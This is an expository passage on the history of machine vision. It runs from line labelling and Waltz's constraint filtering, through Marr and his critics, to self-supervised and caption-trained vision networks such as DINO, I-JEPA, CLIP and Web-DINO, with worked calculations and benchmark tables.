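Line labelling gives each line in a drawing one of four labels. A convex line (+) is an edge that sticks out towards the viewer, with both faces visible, like the near edge of a box. A concave line (−) is a fold that points away from the viewer, like the line where a box meets the table under it. An occluding line is an edge that hides what is behind it, like the top of a box seen against a distant wall. It is marked with an arrow, drawn so that the nearer surface is on the arrow's right. The arrow can point either way along the line, so occluding lines have two possible labels.

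Huffman and Clowes assumed that all faces are flat, that exactly three faces meet at each corner, and that a slight movement of the viewer would not change the drawing's layout. These assumptions leave very few ways to label a junction. In *Lecture 7* of an MIT course on artificial intelligence, Winston derives the full list with cardboard boxes. Three planes that cross at a point cut the space around it into eight parts. To make a corner, one fills some of the parts with solid material and looks at the result from each empty part. With one part filled, the viewer sees three convex lines from some positions and fewer from others. With seven filled, the only view shows three concave lines, as in the corner of a room. Filling three or five parts gives the remaining corners. Filling an even number produces either no corner or one that breaks the three-face rule.

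| Junction | Labellings on paper | Physically possible | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (two lines) | 16 | 6 | Both lines occluding (2 ways), or one occluding and the other convex (2) or concave (2) |
| Fork (three lines spread out, like a Y) | 64 | 5 | All convex, all concave, or one concave and two occluding (3 ways) |
| Arrow (a shaft between two barbs) | 64 | 3 | Shaft convex with both barbs occluding, shaft convex with both barbs concave, or shaft concave with both barbs convex |
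| T (a stem that stops at a crossbar) | 64 | 4 | Crossbar occluding, stem with any label |

A T appears where a nearer object hides part of an edge behind it, so it isn't a real corner. In total, 18 of the 208 combinations are possible. In *Machine Interpretation of Line Drawings*, Sugihara (1986) leaves out the T and counts forks that differ only by rotation as one, which gives 12 out of 104.

In *Generating Semantic Descriptions from Drawings of Scenes with Shadows*, Waltz (1972) compared the labels to letters, the permitted junctions to words, and a fully labelled scene to a sentence, but warned that the analogy could mislead. The labels do form a language-like format, since "convex" means the same thing in every junction where it occurs.

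### Labelling a cube

A drawing of a cube seen from slightly above, with its top and two sides visible, has nine lines. Three run from a fork in the middle to the outline, where each becomes the shaft of an arrow. The arrows are at the bottom, upper left and upper right, and the outline bends at an L between each pair. If each line can have one of four labels, there are 4⁹, or 262,144, possible labellings.

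Waltz's procedure starts by listing every permitted reading at each junction. It deletes a reading if some neighbouring junction has no reading that gives their shared line the same label. Each deletion may leave other readings without a partner, so the program checks the neighbours again until nothing changes. On the cube it works like this:

1. The fork has five readings. Each of its lines is also the shaft of an arrow, and a shaft can only be convex or concave. The three readings with occluding lines therefore go, which leaves "all convex" and "all concave".
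2. At an L, a convex line can only join an occluding line whose nearer surface lies outside the bend. The arrows on the cube's outline allow an occluding line only if its nearer surface lies inside. No line of the outline can therefore be convex.
3. This rules out the arrow reading with convex barbs, which was the only one with a concave shaft. All three shafts must be convex.
4. The fork now loses "all concave", and the three inner lines are settled.
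5. Each arrow still has two readings, with its barbs either both occluding or both concave. Two concave lines cannot meet at an L, and every pair of arrows has an L between them, so at most one arrow can have concave barbs.

The fifth step involves combinations of readings, so it needs a short search after the deletions. Four of the 262,144 labellings survive. If every line of the outline is occluding, the cube floats in space. If the barbs of the bottom arrow are concave, it rests on a table. The other two labellings attach it to a wall behind it, on the left or on the right. All four are sensible, and a program can pick one if it has the information that the cube is floating.

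Waltz extended the method to cracks, shadows and some corners with more than three faces. According to Mackworth, this raised the number of line labels from 4 to 53 and the dictionary to 3,256 entries. Waltz had expected a long search to follow the deletions, but to his amazement they left a single label for every line in the first few scenes he tried. The running time generally grew only in proportion to the number of lines. Owens (1997) points out in *Interpreting line drawings* that labelling is NP-complete, so the hardest drawings would probably take very long to label. Drawings of real blocks are rarely that hard, because their junctions constrain one another so tightly.

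### One line too few or too many

The same tightness makes the method fragile. Suppose the two faces that meet at the line from the fork to the upper-right arrow are equally bright, so the line-finder misses that line. The fork now has only two lines and becomes an L. Both lines are still shafts of arrows, so neither can be occluding, but every L in the dictionary has at least one occluding line. No labelling remains, so the program has no description of the cube at all.

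An extra line can cause the same failure. If a strip of tape runs across the left side of the cube as far as the vertical inner line, it forms a T there. The crossbar of a T must be an occluding edge, but this crossbar is also the shaft of the bottom arrow, and an arrow's shaft cannot be an occluding edge. No set of labels fits, although a person would see a cube with tape on it.

The program can't easily identify which line is at fault, because the contradiction may appear far from its cause. Winston demonstrates this by removing two lines from a drawing that his program had labelled correctly. The program works normally until it reaches a junction in the upper right that it can't label, and then it has to withdraw labels in the lower left that had looked right. Waltz worried more about faulty drawings that happen to have a legal labelling, so that the program doesn't detect the error at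 all.

To handle missing lines, Waltz added entries for junctions that lacked one. He included only the most common kinds, required a complete outline, and acknowledged that the program would generally fail if more than a few lines were missing in other ways. Each new entry also loosens the constraints that made the method work. By the time of Mackworth's review, nobody had built Waltz's procedure into a program that started from a grey-scale image.

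Exact geometry is another source of trouble. A consistent labelling doesn't guarantee that an object can exist, and the method accepts Lionel and Roger Penrose's impossible triangle. Checking the geometry would exclude the triangle, but it would also exclude too many drawings of possible objects. If someone slices the top off a three-sided pyramid, its three sloping edges must still meet at a single point when extended. In a freehand sketch or a digitised photograph they always miss slightly, so a strict program rejects the drawing, while people easily see the pyramid. Sugihara solved this problem for flat-faced objects by identifying and removing the redundant geometrical equations, then letting the program shift the corners a little to satisfy the rest. Rules can therefore tolerate small errors of position, but missing lines and curved, textured objects are harder to handle.

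### Marr's three stages

David Marr, a vision scientist at MIT, wanted to start from the image and rely on general facts about the physical world, not facts about blocks. His book *Vision* appeared in 1982, after his death. It kept the aim of a symbolic description but derived the symbols from measurements in three stages.

The primal sketch records where brightness changes. In a row of pixels with the values 10, 10, 10, 40, 70, 70, 70, the differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 30, 30, 0, 0, and the differences between those are 0, 30, 0, −30, 0. The last list passes from positive to negative at the pixel with the value 40, midway between dark and light, so the program marks an edge there. Before looking for edges, it blurs the image by several different amounts, because blurring removes speckle, while a real edge tends to show up at more than one level of blur. The finished sketch is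 a set of tokens for edges, bars and blobs, each with a position, a direction and a contrast.

The 2.5-D sketch gives the distance and slant of the visible surface in each direction from the viewer. It is based on differences between the two eyes' images and on motion, shading and texture. To match the two eyes' images, Marr assumed that distance mostly changes smoothly across a surface. The sketch is called 2.5-D because it includes the front of a cup, for example, but not the back.

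The 3-D model describes the cup by its own axes and parts, as a cylinder with a handle on one side. This description stays the same as the viewer walks around the table, so the program can compare it with stored models.

Marr's programme was less purely symbolic than line labelling. The 2.5-D sketch is close to an iconic format because it has a value for each direction in view, and only the 3-D model resembles a formula with recombinable parts. The early stages lasted longest, and this kind of edge detection became a standard tool. The 3-D model never worked reliably on ordinary photographs, where outlines are broken and objects such as coats and bushes don't divide into cylinders in any obvious way.

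### Three critics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted this kind of difficulty in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that only beginners follow explicit rules, and that a skilled person responds to a situation as a whole. A rule also has to be applied in the right circumstances. If recognising those circumstances takes another rule, that rule has the same problem, so at some point people must rely on a skill that doesn't involve following rules.

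The history of Waltz's exceptions fits this well, since each new kind of scene needed new entries. But Dreyfus's evidence was largely about what skilled people experience, and people can follow rules they can't state, as speakers do with grammar. The regress shows even less about machines, because a computer's circuits carry out its next instruction without needing a rule for when to apply it. Dreyfus was right that people could not write down the rules for seeing, but that doesn't show that no computation could see. Smolensky later described the same intuitive skills mathematically, in terms of units and weights.

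In a 1982 essay, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter responded to Metafont, the computer scientist Donald Knuth's system in which a short program with adjustable settings draws each letter. Hofstadter argued that no such program could generate every possible A. Trying to write a checklist for the letter shows why. "Two sloping strokes that meet at the top, with a bar between them" excludes an A with a flat top, an A without a bar and the ordinary lower-case *a*. Making the bar optional lets in an upside-down V. Designers also keep inventing As that the checklist's writer hadn't thought of.

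This argument is convincing against checklists of nameable features. Neural networks recognised handwritten digits well by the 1990s without any such list. But a trained network is also a fixed set of numbers, and it too can fail on a sufficiently strange A. The argument therefore can't show that networks succeed where symbols must fail. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum presented a system that represented a handwritten character as a small program of pen strokes and the relations between them, with probabilities learned from recorded drawings in 30 alphabets. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the system had to find another among 20 candidates. It was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people. Symbolic structure can evidently cope with variable handwriting when a machine learns the amount of variation, though it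 would still fail on ornamental As that share no plan of strokes.

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that a robot should keep consulting the world through its sensors instead of maintaining any internal description of it. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected drinks cans from people's desks without a map of the building. It ran simple control loops side by side, each linking some sensor readings to some movement. Brooks also complained that research on blocks left out the hard part of deciding what in a scene was worth describing, because the researchers had already done that.

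The complaint about blocks is fair, because producing a perfect line drawing already requires a great deal of seeing. Brooks's positive proposal is more limited. A robot can look again at a can in front of it, but not at something hidden. The four-month-olds who took the moving rod to be whole must have represented its hidden middle somehow.

### Were the symbols at fault?

A defender of symbols can accept almost all of this criticism and still blame the programs' difficulties on hand-written rules, noisy images and slow computers, none of which is inherent to symbolic representation.

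The point about computing power is sound, but it also applies to neural networks, which could not interpret ordinary rooms in the 1960s and 1970s either. The failures of that period therefore don't show whether symbolic or sub-symbolic representation is better. The system for handwritten characters supports the point about hand-written rules, since it kept symbolic structure and learned the rest.

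Line labelling fails on the damaged cube because an earlier program has already decided, yes or no, whether each line exists, and the rules treat that decision as certain. A program could instead pass on a probability for each line and let a good overall interpretation outweigh a doubtful edge. Its labels would still be symbols. The blocks-world failures are therefore strong evidence against early, irreversible decisions but only weak evidence against a language-like format. However, once most of the processing between the light and the first reliable symbol uses graded numbers, much of perception is no longer symbolic in the sense of Newell and Simon's hypothesis.

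### The ImageNet result of 2012

By then most vision researchers had given up hand-written rules for recognising objects. They designed numerical features by hand, such as summaries of edge directions in each small patch of an image, and trained a classifier to sort images by these features. The annual ImageNet competition tested such systems on photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million labelled examples for training. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's five best guesses.

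In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network that learned both its visual features and how to classify them. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The network had about 60 million adjustable numbers and took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. Its basic design dated from the 1980s, so much of the advance came from more data and faster hardware, which defenders of symbolic AI said they had lacked.

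The result showed that learned features beat designed ones at naming objects in photographs. The runner-up also used numerical features and a trained classifier, so the contest did not test networks against symbols. Some of what the network learned resembled what engineers had already designed. Many units in its first layer came to respond to edges in particular directions, much like the filters that vision researchers had built by hand.

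The score depended only on the network's output labels, so it also couldn't show whether the network had developed anything like symbols inside. Each photograph had a single correct label, so a network that answered "cup" got full marks whether the cup stood to the left of a book, to the right of it or upside down on top. The competition therefore never tested the arrangements that line labelling was built to describe.

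## How does a neural network represent what it sees?

The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest learned its own visual features, but people had to label every training photograph. Later networks learn without labels and still represent photographs of cups in similar ways. This requires a way to describe a scene precisely with numbers that are individually vague, and a training signal that favours useful descriptions.

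### Precise codes from vague units

Hinton and colleagues described coarse coding, in which units that each respond to a wide range of inputs together give a precise code. Suppose three units respond to a dot on a line 5 centimetres long. Unit A is active when the dot lies between 0 and 3 centimetres, unit B between 1 and 4, and unit C between 2 and 5.

| Position of the dot | Active units |
|---|---|
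| 0–1 cm | A |
| 1–2 cm | A and B |
| 2–3 cm | A, B and C |
| 3–4 cm | B and C |
| 4–5 cm | C |

Any one unit locates the dot only to within 3 centimetres, but together they locate it to within 1 centimetre. Three units with separate ranges would divide the line into only three parts.

The benefit of broad units grows with the number of properties to be coded. Imagine a space with *k* dimensions, one for each property, and *n* units that each respond within a zone of radius *r*. The code changes whenever the input crosses the edge of a zone, so accuracy depends on how many edges lie along a path through the space. For zones scattered at random, Hinton and colleagues found that

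accuracy ∝ *n* · *r*ᵏ⁻¹.

For a dot on a flat image (*k* = 2), doubling the radius doubles the accuracy. A short edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to specify (*k* = 6), so doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate.

Broad zones stop working when many features fall within the same zone, because different arrangements of those features then activate the same units. They also suit only tasks in which similar inputs should have similar effects, since neighbouring inputs share most of their active units. Much of vision is like this; for example, a network should still recognise a cup that has moved slightly to the left.

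### From patches to one list of numbers

Many current vision networks are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted from language models. It turns an image into an embedding in four steps:

1. The program cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 768 numbers.
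2. The network multiplies each list by a table of learned weights to get a patch embedding. It then adds a second learned list, the position embedding, which depends only on where the patch was in the photograph.
3. It adds one more list to the sequence, called the class token, which doesn't come from any part of the photograph.
4. All 197 lists pass through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest version). In each layer, the lists exchange information through an operation called attention, and a small network then processes each list separately.

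For attention, the network computes three shorter lists from each list *i*: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all the others and uses the results to mix their values:

*A*ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*), and the output for patch *i* is Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ.

Here *d* is the length of a query. The softmax function turns any list of scores *z* into positive proportions that add up to 1 by replacing each *z*ⱼ with e^*z*ⱼ and dividing by the total. If a patch showing a cup's handle has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three other patches, the proportions are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the handle patch gets most of its new information from the first. Each layer runs several such operations side by side and adds the result to the existing lists.

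After the last layer, the class token's list serves as the embedding of the whole photograph. The patch lists can still be used for tasks that depend on location, such as outlining objects.

This design has very little built-in knowledge about space. The position embeddings initially carry no information about rows or columns, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training on photographs, nearby patches had similar embeddings and a pattern of rows and columns had appeared. The network had learned the layout of the grid. The patches, which are the "words" in the paper's title, are lists of continuous values with no fixed vocabulary, so they are not symbols in the sense used so far.

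Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their networks mainly on labelled photographs, but the architecture doesn't require labels. What the network learns depends on its loss, a number that is computed from its outputs and that training is meant to reduce.

### Agreement between two views

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method for training a network using only unlabelled images. DINO is a form of self-distillation, in which a network learns from a slowly changing copy of itself. The program takes several crops from one photograph and distorts them, for example by blurring them or shifting their colours. One network, the student, receives all the crops, while a second network with the same architecture, the teacher, receives only two large ones. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches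 the teacher's output for another.

Each network ends in a list of *K* numbers, written *g*(*x*) for a crop *x*. A softmax turns these into proportions, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets:

*P*ₜ = softmax((*g*ₜ(*x*) − *c*) / *τ*ₜ), *P*ₛ = softmax(*g*ₛ(*x*′) / *τ*ₛ), loss = −Σᵢ *P*ₜ(*i*) ln *P*ₛ(*i*).

The subscripts stand for teacher and student. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences, with lower values exaggerating them more. The centre *c* is a running average of the teacher's outputs over many photographs. A single training step with three outputs, *τ*ₜ = 0.05 and *τ*ₛ = 0.1, might go like this:

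1. For a large crop showing a cup and a book, the teacher outputs [0.5, 0.4, 0.1]. The centre is [0.5, 0.3, 0.1], so a first value of 0.5 is nothing unusual. Subtracting the centre leaves [0, 0.1, 0].
2. Dividing by 0.05 and applying the softmax gives proportions of about [0.11, 0.79, 0.11].
3. For a small crop showing only the cup, the student outputs [0.3, 0.2, 0.1], which becomes [0.67, 0.24, 0.09].
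4. The loss is 1.41. It is high because the student gives most weight to the first output and the teacher to the second.
5. Training changes the student's weights to raise its second output and lower its first. If the output became [0.2, 0.3, 0.1], the loss would fall to 0.73, close to the minimum of 0.67 for this target.
6. The teacher's weights *θ*ₜ then move slightly towards the student's: *θ*ₜ ← *λθ*ₜ + (1 − *λ*)*θ*ₛ. Caron and colleagues started with *λ* = 0.996, so if a weight is 0.5 in the teacher and 0.6 in the student, the teacher's becomes 0.5004.

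The two networks could also agree perfectly by producing the same output for every photograph, a failure called collapse. They might put all the weight on one output or spread it evenly over all of them. Subtracting the centre prevents the first form of collapse, because an output that is high for every image loses its advantage. But it also pushes the network towards the second form. The teacher's low temperature has the opposite effect. When Caron and colleagues removed either technique, the outputs stopped depending on the image.

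The features also depend on the teacher changing more slowly than the student. When the teacher was an exact copy of the student, the features were no better than chance for identifying ImageNet's categories. A teacher that averaged many past versions of the student performed better than the student throughout training, probably because averaging cancels some of their errors.

### Groups without names

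The outputs in this method act as groups. In the example, the teacher put the photograph mainly in group two, and the student learned to put the crop there too. Nobody names group two or decides what it contains. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used about 256,000 such groups for whole images in a network with 6.7 billion weights. It replaced the centre with a procedure that spreads each batch of images more evenly over the groups.

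Different cups end up together even though the loss never compares one cup with another. The likely reason is the kind of generalisation that Hinton and colleagues described with apes and onions. Photographs of two cups produce similar activity in the network, so a weight change that moves one cup into group two tends to move the other there too. The balancing devices prevent images of everything else from ending up in group two as well.

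Caron and colleagues tested the result by finding the 20 training photographs whose embeddings were closest to that of a new one, then predicting the new photograph's label by a vote among the 20 labels. With their best small network, which was trained without labels, this prediction was correct for 78 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs. The class token's attention also roughly followed the outlines of objects, although nobody had marked those outlines.

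Category-like structure can therefore arise without words in the training signal. But people had collected ImageNet's photographs by category, and most show one prominent object, so two crops of a photograph often share something that has a name. Siméoni and colleagues likewise used only ImageNet images in a tenth of their training batches. So language still helped determine which pictures the network saw. The groups also aren't symbols yet, because nothing in the method combines them by rule.

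### Filling in what is hidden

Another way to learn without labels is to hide part of an image and predict it from the rest. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid about 75 per cent of the patches. One network, the encoder, processes the visible patches, and a smaller one, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to reconstruct the missing pixels. If *H* is the set of hidden patches, *x*ⱼ the true pixels of patch *j* and *x̂*ⱼ the prediction, the loss is the average squared error:

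loss = (1/|*H*|) Σⱼ∈*H* ‖*x̂*ⱼ − *x*ⱼ‖².

Collapse is not a danger here, because the targets are real pixels and a constant answer would usually be wrong. But *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out another shortcut: a network can often fill in a single missing patch by copying its neighbours. Yang, Li and colleagues hid blocks of four by four patches instead, which forces the network to use more distant parts of the image. In one example, it filled in a hidden person from the person's reflection. Blocks of eight by eight patches were too large to predict.

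They also found that the most useful features in the original design could appear well before the encoder's last layer, in one case at layer 20 of 32. They suspected that the decoder was too weak, so the encoder's later layers had to help fill in pixels. A deeper decoder improved the features, but one that was too powerful could do work that the encoder should do.

Some details are impossible to predict from the surroundings, such as the exact weave of a tablecloth behind the cup. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 100, the best prediction under squared error is 50, which is never correct, and training still penalizes the error. Assran and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, therefore trained their network, I-JEPA, to predict the embeddings of hidden regions instead of their pixels.

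In I-JEPA, a target encoder processes the complete image, and the program selects four blocks of its output, each covering 15 to 20 per cent of the image. A second encoder sees a large region with those blocks cut out. From this encoder's output and the positions of the missing patches, a predictor estimates their embeddings. With *s*ⱼ for the target embedding of patch *j*, *ŝ*ⱼ for its prediction, and *B*ᵢ for the patches in block *i*, the loss over *M* blocks is

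loss = (1/*M*) Σᵢ Σⱼ∈*B*ᵢ ‖*ŝ*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ‖².

If the target encoder leaves out the weave of the tablecloth, the predictor doesn't have to reproduce it. But if the target encoder left out everything, the predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless. I-JEPA avoids this much as DINO does, by making the target encoder's weights a moving average of the context encoder's weights.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced this device with a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a round cloud, spread equally in all directions. Embeddings that collapse to a single point incur the penalty. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the trained embeddings do not form such a cloud. In a round cloud, an embedding's length is independent of its direction, but matching different views of an image makes the two dependent. Evidently,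 the embeddings don't have to form a round cloud to avoid collapse. According to *Human-JEPA* (2026), researchers have also extended embedding prediction to video, audio and three-dimensional scans.

### Matching pictures with captions

Unlike these methods, CLIP needs text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network turns images into embeddings, another does the same for captions, and both are trained to match each image in a batch with its caption.

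For a batch of *N* pairs, let *sᵢⱼ* be the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, divided by a temperature. The similarity is the product of their embeddings after scaling both to length 1. The loss is

loss = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ln(e^*sᵢᵢ* / Σⱼ e^*sᵢⱼ*) + ln(e^*sᵢᵢ* / Σⱼ e^*sⱼᵢ*)].

The first logarithm measures how well each image picks out its caption, and the second how well each caption picks out its image. In a batch of three, the similarities before division might be:

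| | "a cup and a book" | "a dog in a field" | "a fox in a field" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the cup and book | **0.5** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of the dog | 0.1 | **0.5** | 0.3 |
| Photograph of the fox | 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.3** |

With a temperature of 0.1, the scores in the first row become 5, 2 and 1, and the softmax gives the correct caption a proportion of 0.94. The correct caption's proportion is 0.87 for the dog's photograph but only 0.26 for the fox's, because the fox's photograph is closer to the dog's caption. The average of the negative logarithms of these three proportions is 0.52. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.38, and the loss is the average of the two results, 0.45. Training will mostly move the fox's photograph towards its own caption and away from the dog's, which requires the image network to encode whatever distinguishes foxes from dogs.

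Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs and let training adjust the temperature, which started at 0.07. They had first trained a network to predict the exact wording of each caption. The network learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as efficiently when it only had to predict which words appeared, regardless of order, and another four times as efficiently when it matched images with captions instead. Much of the captions' contribution in these experiments therefore came from the distinctions they supplied, and little of it depended on grammar.

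Once the model is trained, a user can type in category names and see which is closest to a new photograph. DINO's groups don't allow this without further work, because no text has been connected to them.

### What each signal keeps

| Training signal | Rewards keeping | Rewards or permits discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between crops | Whatever crops of one photograph share | Whatever the distortions change, such as exact colour and position in the frame |
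| Predicting pixels | Anything that helps to reconstruct colour and brightness | Small details that add little to the total error |
| Predicting embeddings | Content that the surroundings make predictable | Unpredictable detail |
| Matching captions | Whatever separates one caption from the others in the batch | Whatever captions rarely mention |

Two crops of the photograph of the cup and the book may share the grain of the table and the direction of the light. Encoding these features can help a network trained to represent the two crops similarly, though hardly anyone would mention them in a caption. Encoding the book helps less if it appears in only one crop.

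Agreement can also come at the expense of local detail. Siméoni and colleagues found that the longer they trained, the better their network became at classifying whole photographs. After about 200,000 steps, however, it became worse at assigning parts of a photograph to the right objects. The patch embeddings were growing more like the summary of the whole image. The repair, called Gram anchoring, compares every pair of patches in an image. If *X*ₛ contains the student's patch embeddings, one per row and scaled to length 1, and *X*₉ contains those from an earlier version of the teacher, the added loss is

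‖*X*ₛ*X*ₛᵀ − *X*₉*X*₉ᵀ‖².

Each entry in these products is the similarity between two patches. The embeddings can change as long as these similarities stay close to their earlier values. Adding this loss quickly restored much of the lost performance. But as *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, preserving the similarities does not guarantee that a patch's colours and other pixel-level properties remain recoverable.

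Researchers disagree about how much visual detail a network should keep. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) repeats the common view that predicting pixels usually produces less abstract features. Yang and colleagues reply that pixels contain information at every level, from texture to the relations between objects, and that a method that discards the lower levels may lose something useful.

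*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why both sides could be right. The paper analyses linear networks, which are much simpler than transformers, on data that mixes useful features with irrelevant noise. When the noise is weak, reconstruction is preferable because it depends less on well-chosen distortions. When the noise is strong, matching embeddings works better, because noise accounts for much of the reconstruction error and a network with limited capacity uses that capacity to reproduce the noise.

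They also proved that enough data can make up for distortions that differ too much from the noise, but only if the data is labelled. In one of their experiments, fog in the pictures made a network trained on agreement separate categories less clearly, and adding fog to the distortions improved the separation. Human knowledge thus enters this kind of training without words, when somebody decides which changes don't matter. A network trained to ignore shifts in colour may be good at recognising fruit but poor at telling whether it is ripe.

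When a network learns from captioned images, which properties it represents depends on what people write in the captions. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) tested this by varying only the captions for a set of images of handwritten digits, which differed in colour, size, thickness and other properties. When the captions always mentioned one property, such as colour, that property had more influence on which images the network treated as similar. As the captions mentioned more properties, the network's bias towards the digits themselves shrank and its accuracy rose.

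The same explanation fits the bias towards objects in networks trained on ordinary captions. A caption is more likely to mention a given object in the picture than a given attribute, even though words for attributes such as colour were more common overall than words for objects in one collection of two billion captioned images. The image network computes its embedding without access to the caption, so it does best by giving the most weight to what the caption will probably mention.

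A network biased towards objects can still hold information about attributes. Across 98 networks, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear link between a stronger object bias and worse attribute recognition. Networks that were better at recognizing objects also tended to be better at recognizing attributes.

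## Can a machine learn to see without language in its training?

Engineers often attach a vision network to a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. For several years, networks trained on captioned images worked better for this than networks trained on images alone, and many researchers credited the captions. But the two kinds of network had also been trained on very different images. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original CLIP, which learned from captions, processed 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, while the original DINO, which did not, processed 384 million, all from ImageNet. A fair test of whether captions help has to train both kinds on the same images.

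### The same two billion images

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two sets of vision transformers on 2 billion captioned images from MetaCLIP, a collection gathered from the web. One set learned to match the images with their captions, as CLIP does. The other, called Web-DINO, learned from the images alone, using DINOv2, a later version of the DINO method. Each set included networks with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights), and each network processed each image about once during training.

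The test consisted of 16 sets of questions about pictures, four in each of four categories: general questions, questions that need outside knowledge, questions about text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions about things like position and distance. A vision network can't read a question, so Fan and colleagues attached each one to the same language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They first trained a small adapter to convert the vision network's output into lists the language model could use. Then they trained the adapter and the language model together on questions and answers about pictures. The vision network's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it learned nothing from this training. The average scores, in per cent, were as follows.

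| Parameters | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3 billion | 5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO (images only) | 49.0 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 52.3 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.5 | 53.0 |

CLIP stopped improving after 3 billion parameters, while Web-DINO, which learns only from images, improved with each increase in size and led from 5 billion. The exact crossing point is weak evidence, because the lead at 5 billion is only 0.3 points and CLIP's own score fell by 0.7 points between 3 and 5 billion. Web-DINO's steady improvement is more convincing.

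The averages hide large differences between the categories:

| Category | Web-DINO, 1 billion | CLIP, 1 billion | Web-DINO, 7 billion | CLIP, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 71.1 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| Knowledge | 46.1 | 46.2 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Text and charts | 23.3 | 36.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Vision-centric | 55.6 | 54.2 | 61.5 | 55.4 |

Among the small networks, nearly all of CLIP's advantage came from reading text and charts. Among the large ones, Web-DINO was still behind in reading but six points ahead on vision-centric questions. When Fan and colleagues trained the largest Web-DINO on 8 billion images in total, about four passes through the collection, its score for text and charts rose to 39.4, which closed the gap with a CLIP network of the same size.

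The extra training lowered a linear probe's score from 49.1 to 42.1 on a standard test of assigning each part of a photograph to the right kind of object, and it increased errors in judging distance. This resembles the loss of local detail that Siméoni and colleagues found when they trained their own network for a long time.

Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing pixels, also improved with size when trained on the same images, from 49.2 at 1 billion parameters to 51.5 at 5 billion, so the improvement is not limited to DINO. But Web-DINO networks trained only on ImageNet scored about 46 at every size. Earlier image-only networks therefore probably fell behind largely because they were trained on too narrow a range of pictures.

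If "linguistic supervision" means text paired with images, these results are strong evidence that a machine can learn to see without it.

### Where language still got in

Pictures from the web are full of signs, labels and screenshots, so Web-DINO was trained on a great deal of writing. Xie and Alanwar therefore go too far when they cite the Web-DINO study as evidence that visual representations trained "with no language at all" can match language-supervised ones.

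Fan and colleagues tested how much Web-DINO's performance depended on writing in its training images. A small vision-language model found readable text in 50.3 per cent of the images and charts, tables or documents in 1.3 per cent. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO network on each subset, using 2 billion images counting repeats. The score on questions about text and charts rose from 26.8 with all the images to 33.2 with the images containing text, and to 40.4 with the charts, tables and documents, though the score on general questions fell from 72.8 to 70.7. CLIP scored 36.1 on text and charts at the same size with the full collection. Web-DINO thus learned to represent writing well without anyone telling it what the writing said.

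CLIP was not trained on the selected images, so this comparison does not rule out that adding captions to them would help. Fan and colleagues also did not train a network only on images without writing, which would test more directly whether a network needs exposure to words.

Language also influenced which images were in the collection. MetaCLIP keeps an image only if its caption contains an entry from a list of about half a million words and phrases, taken mainly from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet. It also limits how many images a common entry can contribute. Web-DINO was therefore trained on images of a broad and fairly even selection of things that people have names for. It wasn't given the entry each image had matched, so it couldn't use the list to learn that two pictures both showed cups, but the list made the collection more likely to contain plenty of cups. It is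 an open question whether the result would hold for images that nobody had selected.

The language model in the test is less of a problem. It can sometimes guess an answer without using the picture, but both kinds of vision network were paired with the same language model, so guessing doesn't easily explain the difference between them. It also can't recover visual detail that a fixed vision network has discarded. Some tests need no language model. To estimate distance, for example, a linear probe turns the network's output directly into numbers. The largest Web-DINO had an error of 0.376, compared with 0.415 for the official MetaCLIP network, which is smaller but was trained on more images.

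### Word meanings learned from pictures

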